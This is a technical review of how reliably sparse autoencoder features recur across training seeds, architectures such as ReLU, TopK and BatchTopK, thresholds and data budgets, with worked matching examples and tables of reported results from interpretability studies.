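In trained SAEs, decoder similarity and activation similarity often agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity explained 87% of the variance in activation similarity. But this agreement depends on each decoder direction being paired with its own encoder weights. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copied SAEs trained on image models and shuffled the encoder weights among the features without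 changing the decoder directions. All 640 features tested had a decoder cosine of 1 with their counterpart in the copy, but ablating the counterpart never reproduced the effect of ablating the original feature.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

**Nearest-neighbour matching** pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to trace features from layer to layer.

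**One-to-one matching** allows each feature only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The two methods can give different answers, as in this invented table of decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching from the A features pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. With a threshold of 0.7, all three A features have a counterpart. Matching from the B features pairs both B1 and B2 with A1, but B2's cosine is only 0.60, so only two of the three B features have a counterpart.

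The Hungarian algorithm chooses the complete set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 2.00. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead raises the total to 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.75 = 2.25, the highest possible. Two of these pairs pass the threshold. The result leaves out the most similar pair in the table, A1 and B1, because A2 has no other good match.

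*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also uses a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the threshold. Only A3 and B3 would qualify. The same nine numbers therefore give one, two or three shared features, depending on the rule.

Real dictionaries seem to have fewer such conflicts. Paulo and Belrose found that most features' one-to-one partner was also their nearest neighbour, and that the share of features above 0.7 was almost the same with either method. Their stricter definition of a shared feature requires it to have the same partner whether the SAEs are matched by encoder weights or by decoder directions, with both cosines at least 0.7.

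Other studies use the same cut-off with different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the strict share and the share of features whose nearest neighbour passes the 0.7 cut-off. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if its nearest neighbour passes in every other SAE and unstable if it passes in none, and leaves the rest unlabeled.

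The similarity measure used to pair features may matter less. In a test on the vision model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired features once by decoder cosine and once by how strongly they responded to 50,000 images. The average decoder cosine between ReLU SAEs was 0.525 with the first pairing and 0.496 with the second, and the architectures ranked in the same order both times.

### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

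A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two directions counted as shared can still differ a great deal. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, write that they chose 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", though they had some evidence for it. They added each feature of a 1,536-feature GPT-2 SAE to a 768-feature SAE, one at a time. Adding a feature should improve reconstruction if it carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already represents that feature.

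| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Improved reconstruction | Worsened reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The threshold predicted the result for 80% of the features. Most of the errors were features above 0.7 that still added something, so a higher cut-off might be better for claiming that two features are the same. The best value also varies between SAEs. Leask and colleagues kept 0.7 for GPT-2 but used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

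Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of their matched pairs form two clusters, one high and one low. The exact threshold matters unless the clusters are cleanly separated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) varied the threshold for several types of GPT-2 SAE. As the threshold rose, the share of stable features fell for every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. A comparison between designs may therefore hold across thresholds even though the percentages change.

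The choice of threshold can greatly change the number of features counted as shared. Peng and colleagues compared two SAEs, each with 131,072 features, trained on different text-embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector). They matched the features by the correlation of their activations and found about 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) at a threshold of 0.7 and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5.

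A threshold of 0.7 is also stricter for some measures than for others. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs of a tiny language model, TinyStories-1M. About 1% of features had a counterpart at 0.7 by decoder cosine, compared with 29% to 31% by activation similarity. Part of this gap probably arises because the SAEs keep 16 of 64 features active on each token, so unrelated features are often active together. Two independent features that are each active on a quarter of tokens, always at the same strength, would have an activation similarity of 0.25. The same calculation gives about 0.005 for an SAE that keeps 32 of 6,144 features active.

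### Splitting, absorption and the search for standard units

One-to-one matching assumes that two dictionaries divide information into the same pieces, but larger SAEs often divide it more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Bussmann and Leask found a feature for weekdays in the 768-feature GPT-2 SAE and separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one with 49,152 features. The weekday feature can be matched with only one of these, so at least six of the seven days must go unmatched or be matched with an unrelated feature.

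Absorption causes a different problem. In the earlier example, the "Lily" feature also represents that the name is female, so its direction is a mixture of a specific part and a general one. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally strong, the mixture has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each. This is barely above the usual threshold, so a small further difference would make the match fail.

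Leask and colleagues' results suggest that no dictionary size gives a standard set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible. Small SAEs are incomplete. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE has a feature for "make sure", but the closest feature in the 768-feature SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to it. The features of larger SAEs are often combinations of simpler ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second solution, even though it contains no new information.

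To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature SAE. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and Germany. Overall, the parts it found explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, so the parts are meaningful but leave out a good deal.

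Peng and colleagues' results, published in October 2026, support the idea of standard units more strongly. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on each of the two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE. They also found that a general feature can become less active and then recover as SAEs get larger. In the smallest SAE for one of the models, a feature for the prefix "a" was active on 88% to 99% of examples beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". At 2,048 features this fell to 24% to 39%, because separate features represented the longer prefixes instead. At 131,072 features it was back to 93% to 98%, and the specific features were still present. The dip disappeared when they allowed more active features in the smaller SAEs, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features causes much of the splitting.

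These two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The 70% is a share of the small dictionary, about 2,900 features. That is 2% of the largest SAE, so many of the other features could still be new or composite. Peng and colleagues also studied embeddings of whole texts and raised the number of active features (L0) as the dictionary grew, while Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs all had an L0 of about 35 to 44. Nobody seems to have repeated the test for returning features on a residual stream.

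### Optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to let one feature correspond to several. The method treats each dictionary as a distribution of weight over its features and looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

1. Weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation. Divide by the total so that each dictionary's weights sum to 1. Features that are often or strongly active count for more.
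2. Give each pair of features a cost, $c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k))$. The cost is 0 for proportional activations and 2 for features that are never active together.
3. Find the plan $P$ that moves all the weight at the lowest total cost. $P_{jk}$ is the weight that goes from feature $j$ to feature $k$. Each feature must send out exactly its own weight $a_j$, and each feature in the other dictionary must receive exactly its own weight $b_k$.

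The total cost, $\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}$, measures how different the dictionaries are, and each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of feature $j$ that goes to feature $k$.

Suppose one SAE has a feature that is active at strength 1 on ten tokens. Another SAE splits it into two, active on six and four of those tokens at the same strength. The energies are in the ratio 10 to 6 to 4, so the original feature has a weight of 1 and the new ones 0.6 and 0.4. Only one plan is possible:

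| New feature | Weight received | Activation similarity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on six tokens | 60% | $6/\sqrt{10 \times 6} = 0.77$ | 0.45 |
| Active on four tokens | 40% | $4/\sqrt{10 \times 4} = 0.63$ | 0.74 |

One-to-one matching by activation similarity would pair the original feature with the larger part and leave the smaller part unmatched. Transport matches the original to both parts, but the total cost is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.74, or about 0.57, so even a perfect split counts as a substantial difference between the dictionaries.

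The fractions can also mislead. All the weight must be assigned, so a feature with no real counterpart still gets partners, even though they match it poorly. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a penalty that spreads the weight out, which makes the plan unique and quick to compute but makes the matches less precise. When they compared Pythia-160M SAEs with themselves, only about 29% of the weight stayed on the correct feature, even at the weaker of their two main penalty settings. For GPT-2 SAEs, about 80% did.

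One study trained five TopK SAEs, differing only in their seeds, for each of seven combinations of model and dictionary size. The models were TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In TinyStories-1M, the same SAEs agreed less on stories about families than on stories about animals. The average cost, which is higher when SAEs agree less, was 1.054 for families and 1.028 for animals, and the difference persisted across 20 seeds. About 64% of the difference came from changes in each feature's energy, and the rest from changes in which features were active together. The effect did not carry over to the three larger models, where the confidence intervals for the difference included zero with ten seeds and 3,072 features.

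In the three larger models, a more consistent finding is that the dictionaries disagree disproportionately on weak features. The most energetic features together held about half the energy but accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost, while the weakest held about a tenth of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40%. Each SAE has only 2 to 16 of the strong features, which are often active on punctuation and common function words. SAEs can therefore agree well on the features that do most of the reconstruction and still disagree on the much larger number of weak ones.

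The method also shows when one feature covers part of another, which a one-to-one match would hide. Two TinyStories-1M features from different SAEs both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but that was only 55% of the weight the second received.

It is less clear how much allowing several partners helps. Li tried to reproduce the effect of ablating one feature by ablating a weighted combination of all the features in another SAE. Li tested 640 features per setting, each against four other SAEs, for a total of 2,560 cases per setting. In one setting, the combination succeeded in 1,852 cases and the single best match in 1,790. Feature splitting therefore can't explain many of the failures in that setting, although the experiment used image models and relatively small SAEs.

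### Choosing a measure for a claim

| Claim | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two features add the same direction | Decoder cosine similarity | They may be active on different tokens |
| Two features have the same trigger | Activation similarity, on text relevant to the claim | They may add different directions |
| Two features have the same effect | Comparison of outputs after ablating each | They may produce that effect in different ways |

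Steering adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations whether or not the feature is active, so the cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions is a reasonable guide to whether a steering result should carry over from one SAE to another. An explanation of what a feature responds to carries over only if both features activate on the same inputs.

Hoang and colleagues chose task features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on nearly every prompt. Measuring activation similarity on those prompts alone would be a misleading test of whether two features have the same triggers, because any two features that are always active at a steady strength have a similarity close to 1. The comparison should include ordinary text or use a correlation that subtracts each feature's average activation.

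A claim about ablation needs the third measure. Li tested it on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with ReLU SAEs that differed only in their seeds. A matched pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two ablations' effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

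The 0.7 threshold worked in one direction only. No pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, but in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. A formula from the same study helps to explain why. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the features' strengths, the relative squared difference between what the two features add to the layer is

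$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With equal strengths and $c = \rho = 0.7$, this is 1.02, slightly worse than removing the first feature. For it to be 0.25, $c$ and $\rho$ would both have to be about 0.94.

This difference takes much less compute to measure than the change in the output because the later layers don't have to run. When used to predict whether a pair would pass, it was wrong in 23 to 34 of 2,560 cases per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. It can still be misleading, as with one pair that differed by only 0.18 at the layer but by 0.45 at the output on images Li had not used before.

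## Retraining an autoencoder: how many features return

Suppose a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE trained on the same layer share 40% of their features. The other 60% could differ because of the sparsity rule, or only because the two SAEs started from different random weights. Training one architecture twice with different seeds helps separate these explanations. If two TopK SAEs also share only 40%, the sparsity rule may have made no difference. Two architectures will not normally share more features than two runs of one architecture, so the overlap between runs is the natural first measurement.

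A possible exception would be a ReLU SAE that learned only the features every TopK SAE finds. All of its features would have a match in any TopK SAE, even though two TopK SAEs would still differ in their other features.

### Same data, different starting weights

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They used a strict definition that counts a feature as returning only if its encoder and decoder matches agree. Only about 30% of features returned in SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, while 42% returned in SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP block of Pythia-160M.

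Training more SAEs doesn't recover all the missing features. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the results much better than one that falls to zero.

Some of these one-off features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature is active. The feature paired with it in another SAE responds to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Someone who trained only the other SAE would not have found the citation feature.

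Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less when they had larger dictionaries or more active features, and agreed more when they were trained for longer. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

### The conflict over ReLU and TopK

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported nearly the opposite ranking four months later. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens each time. To compare two runs, they found the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

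$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\big|$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ are the paired decoder directions, scaled to length one, and $m$ is the number of features. The score, called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, is 1 if the dictionaries are identical.

| Architecture | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
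| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK comes first on both models and ReLU comes last. But two studies from 2026 agree with Paulo and Belrose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, researchers compared five architectures on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. They call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%:

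| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. At an L0 of just over 60, the stable share is 29 percentage points higher for ReLU than for TopK, but the ReLU SAE reconstructs activations less well. It may be fairer to compare the ReLU SAE at an L0 of 91 with the TopK SAE at an L0 of 32, because they explain almost the same share of the variance. The gap between those two is about 15 points, roughly half as large. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because elsewhere the study reports a stable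 share of 45% for what appears to be the same TopK configuration with an L0 of 64.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison on eight models, with an L0 close to 60 for every SAE. On every model, ReLU had the highest share of live features with a counterpart in another run, at 71.0% to 83.5%, compared with 46.5% to 66.8% for TopK and 43.2% to 70.3% for BatchTopK. On Gemma-2-2B, where Song and colleagues had found the reverse, the shares were 73.8% for ReLU and 58.3% for TopK.

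### What could explain the conflict

Part of the conflict comes from comparing an average similarity with the share of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues found that 83% of the TopK feature pairs from two Pythia-160M runs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. If the average for these runs was also 0.82, between 53% and 83% of the pairs must have been above 0.7, which is roughly in line with the other studies. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average of 0.79 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, with 64% of features returning in both other runs, so the average can be near 0.8 even when about a third of the features fail to return in both.

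The choice of measure probably doesn't explain why ReLU came last. If the features that returned had a cosine of 0.9 and the rest had 0.1, a score of 0.47 would mean only about 46% returned.

Dead features are a better candidate explanation. Song and colleagues averaged over the whole dictionary, and a dead feature stays close to its random starting direction, which has no counterpart in another run. They note that many ReLU features had a similarity near zero and attribute this to dead features. If half of the ReLU dictionary were dead and averaged a similarity of 0.1, while the live half averaged 0.85, the score would be about 0.48, almost exactly what they found. Song and colleagues don't say how many features were dead, so this is a guess. Dead features would also help to explain JumpReLU's low score on Pythia-160M, where they found dead features too.

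The GPT-2 results support this explanation. Training used an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, and only 0.3% of ReLU features at an L0 of 62 were unstable. Since dead features would almost always count as unstable, nearly all features in the dictionary must have been alive. With so few dead features, ReLU was the most stable architecture.

Delisle and Tan leave dead features out of the count, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also excludes features whose encoder and decoder have collapsed or barely agree. An SAE in which many features die has a smaller working dictionary, and smaller dictionaries may be easier to reproduce. Two SAEs could therefore share a high percentage of their live features but few features in total. The GPT-2 comparison avoids this problem because its percentages cover the whole dictionary.

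Tuning also affects the scores. Song and colleagues chose the sparsity setting with the highest score for each architecture, so they compared the best version of each instead of versions with the same L0. The best TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. TopK SAEs do better at low $k$. On GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. On Pythia-70M, it was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most features died at $k = 256$, but even among those that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. The best ReLU setting on Pythia-160M was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

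Song and colleagues gave every architecture the same number of features, so width can't explain the ranking. Width might help explain why Paulo and Belrose's percentages are so low, but its effect isn't consistent. In the paper with the GPT-2 comparison, widening TopK SAEs from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the stable share from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 51% to 32% at layer 7.

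### Why an L1 penalty makes features more stable

Delisle and Tan offer a mechanism and a direct test of it. Suppose an activation is $av$, where $v$ has length one and $a$ is positive. One feature along $v$ can rebuild it with an activation of $a$. Two features on opposite sides of $v$ can do so as well:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u$$

Here $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. If both features have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel and they add up to $av$. The TopK loss is the same for both solutions as long as there is room for two active features, and another run may settle on a different $u$. But the two activations add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is more than $a$ and reaches $2a$ at an angle of 60 degrees. An L1 penalty therefore favours the single feature, whose direction is the same in every run.

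To isolate the effect of an L1 penalty, Delisle and Tan added one to TopK SAEs and changed nothing else. On Pythia-1.4B, the share of live features that returned after retraining rose from 62.5% to 79.4%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 62.3 and reconstruction error rose by about 3%. On GPT-2, a weaker penalty raised the share from 45.8% to 57.3% with almost no change in reconstruction. So the penalty itself improves stability, and it can do so with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

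Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for TopK relies on a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly from $k$ features at a time. If different combinations of $k$ features always produce different activations, two such dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. But the theorem requires the data to contain a particular set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ combinations. For $m = 16{,}384$ features and $k = 20$, that is about $10^{133}$ activations, and Song and colleagues trained on $5 \times 10^8$. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but not which architecture agrees more in practice.

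Their experiments on artificial data show that runs can also disagree when an SAE has more features than the data, because each run can represent the same true features in a slightly different way. A TopK SAE with 160 features, trained on data built from only 80, matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77.

Overall, the evidence favours ReLU as the more reproducible architecture when sparsity is similar and few features die. Recomputing Song and colleagues' scores without dead features and at matched L0 would test this with little compute.

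### Which features return

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives the most detailed results for individual features. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with $k = 64$ and counted, for each feature, how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

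Removing stable features affected reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They did this to make the comparison fair, because stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. In explanations of the features written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features but only 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words starting with "El", while a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar expressions.

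How often a feature activates only roughly predicts whether it will return when the autoencoder is retrained. In the Pythia-160M TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. But Paulo and Belrose found many frequently active features that didn't return.

Unstable features may still represent something that every run finds. If the directions of 20 features all lie in one plane, for example, many different sets of directions can describe that plane, so each run may learn a different set. The GPT-2 researchers built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time but the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

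In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for its own. This suggests that the runs cover the same region of activation space with different features. That region is far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable features. Two random 500-dimensional subspaces would also overlap a great deal, so the artificial example shows a possible cause of instability but doesn't prove that it is the main one.

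Agreement between runs depends on what the model has learned. For SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply. Explanations of individual features could still score well, so a high-scoring explanation is not enough to show that a feature will return when the SAE is retrained.

### Effects of training data

In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the share of stable features was still rising slowly.

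Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the share of features with a match in the reference:

| Model | Architecture | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
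| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features settle, so the usual quality measures barely reflect this difference. One such measure is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. On Gemma-2-2B, this share was only 0.005 lower for ReLU and 0.007 lower for BatchTopK at 5 million tokens than at 500 million.

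ReLU has the higher share throughout, but the two architectures may not have had the same width on Gemma-2-2B. Ghosh and colleagues use a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 features and a ReLU SAE with about 65,000 as their main examples, and they don't give widths for the matching results. On Qwen3-8B, all their SAEs had about 65,000 features, and ReLU still had the higher share. L0, the average number of active features per token, may also have differed. They set it to about 80 or 160 for BatchTopK, while some of their ReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had an L0 above 900.

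The SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features from the 5-million-token and 500-million-token ReLU SAEs. In two of the examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the starting weights were independent, a matched pair would share a number only about once in 16,384 cases, even in the paper's smaller dictionaries, so two out of three would be very unlikely.

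At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK features on Gemma-2-2B, although only 2.2% passed the 0.7 threshold. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that recognisable counterparts emerge early. But if the SAEs shared a starting point, a feature that keeps some of its starting direction will tend to match the feature that started in the same place, even if the two have learned different things. Feature 2782 may be an example. Its average similarity to its counterpart was below 0.2, and it responded to the word "average" in one SAE and to mathematical formatting in the other. With different seeds, the shares in the table would probably be lower.

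It's also unclear whether the small budgets failed because of too little data or too little training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps the same for every budget. These can't both be true, because at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the 5-million-token SAEs stopped after 2,400 steps, their sparsity penalty never reached full strength, which was supposed to take 5,000 steps.

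Delisle and Tan's results suggest that training length has a large effect on how many features return. They trained on 5 million activations, using each about 16 times, and 58% of the TopK features on Gemma-2-2B returned with another seed. The comparison isn't exact, because their dictionaries were smaller, their definition of a returning feature was looser, and both runs used the same text.

Data order seems to matter less. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, 45.8% of TopK features returned when the order was fixed and 46.5% when it varied. *Neighbor Crowding* warns, however, that giving every run the same data in the same order, as most of these studies do, probably makes features easier to match. The GPT-2 runs all drew on the same pool of activations, so they don't show what would happen with entirely different text.

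### Important features can be the least stable

Researchers studying a task usually care about the features with the largest effects, but Delisle and Tan found that in several models these were less likely to return than features in general. They ranked TopK features by how much ablating each one hurt next-token prediction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, 5% to 11% of the top 50 returned in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all live features.

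They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Because of these values, a single direction accounts for about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction from dozens of features whose components perpendicular to it cancel, and each training run uses a different set of features. Ablating one of them disrupts the cancellation, which makes the feature look important.

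Massive activations affect Gemma-2-2B, which several of the task experiments used, much less. About 87% of its top 50 features returned when Delisle and Tan ranked features by ablation, but only 46% returned with one attribution method and 34% with another. Both attribution figures are below the 58% for the whole dictionary. The rankings used Wikipedia text, so the figures could be different for a specific task. Still, task features chosen by attribution may be less reproducible than those chosen by ablation, even in this model.

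In ReLU SAEs, about 95% to 99% of the top 50 features return after retraining in all eight models. For TopK SAEs in GPT-2, ignoring the first token when ranking features raised the share that return from 5.5% to 70%, with no further training.

### Repeating a task-overlap measurement

Hoang and colleagues measured each overlap between in-context tasks in a single trained SAE. In their TopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, copying and word content share four features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that 48% of features are stable and 2% are unstable in TopK SAEs of the same width on that layer. The remaining features, about half, return in some runs but not others.

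The four shared features may be more stable than average, since they are active on nearly every prompt. If each has an 85% chance of returning, close to the rate for Gemma-2-2B's most damaging features, and these chances are independent, all four would return about 52% of the time. If one were missing and each task used a separate feature in its place, the IoU would drop by about a third.

Losing a feature doesn't necessarily change the overlap between tasks, because the new SAE might represent the same information with a different feature that both tasks also use. The best test is therefore to repeat the whole measurement by training several SAEs with different seeds, selecting each task's features again in each one, and reporting the average overlap and its range. This doesn't require matching features between SAEs, because each overlap is measured within a single SAE. A difference in overlap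 between ReLU and TopK SAEs would be convincing only if it were clearly larger than the differences between seeds.

Claims about individual features need the same check. For example, an SAE trained with another seed might not contain the general translation feature that Kharlapenko and colleagues found.

Retraining large SAEs takes a lot of compute, and many public SAEs come from a single seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a screen that needs less compute and predicts whether a TopK feature is stable from six statistics of one SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The most useful statistic is how close a feature's decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Surprisingly, features with closer neighbours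 are more likely to return. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after the researchers rescaled the statistics. They haven't tested it on other architectures.

A researcher with enough computing power for several runs could also build a more stable dictionary. The GPT-2 researchers pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that returned most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and was slightly better at predicting a concept from a single feature (0.67 against 0.66). Measuring task overlap in such a dictionary would make the result depend less on any one seed, although some of the features became less reproducible during the extra training.

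## Comparing ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries directly

To show that the architecture matters, a study has to find larger differences between two architectures than between two seeds of one architecture. It also has to keep everything else about the SAEs the same, especially how many features are active on each token.

### Five architectures on one set of activations

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on the same activations and compared their decoder directions. This was a side check in a study of how training on mathematics problems changes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt at 13 checkpoints during the model's training and pooled the results. A feature counts as amplified if its average activation rose during that training.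 In their main SAE, the most amplified features respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and other formatting.

For each pair of SAEs, they took the most amplified features and measured how close each one's decoder direction came to any in the other SAE's list:

| SAEs compared | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, with each other | About 0.30 |
| ReLU with JumpReLU | 0.81 |
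| One SAE from each of these groups | Near random |
| Random directions | About 0.05 |

A cosine of 0.30 is well above chance but far below the usual threshold of 0.7. If it is an average, it could mean that about a third of the features have a close counterpart and the rest have none, or that every feature has only a weak counterpart. Du and colleagues don't give the individual values.

The figure may also understate how much the dictionaries share, because a feature could exist in both but be amplified enough to make only one of the lists. The baseline suggests that the lists were short. In the activations' 1,536 dimensions, the closest of about 25 random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.05 with a given feature, while the closest of 12,288, the number of features in the main SAE, would have about 0.10.

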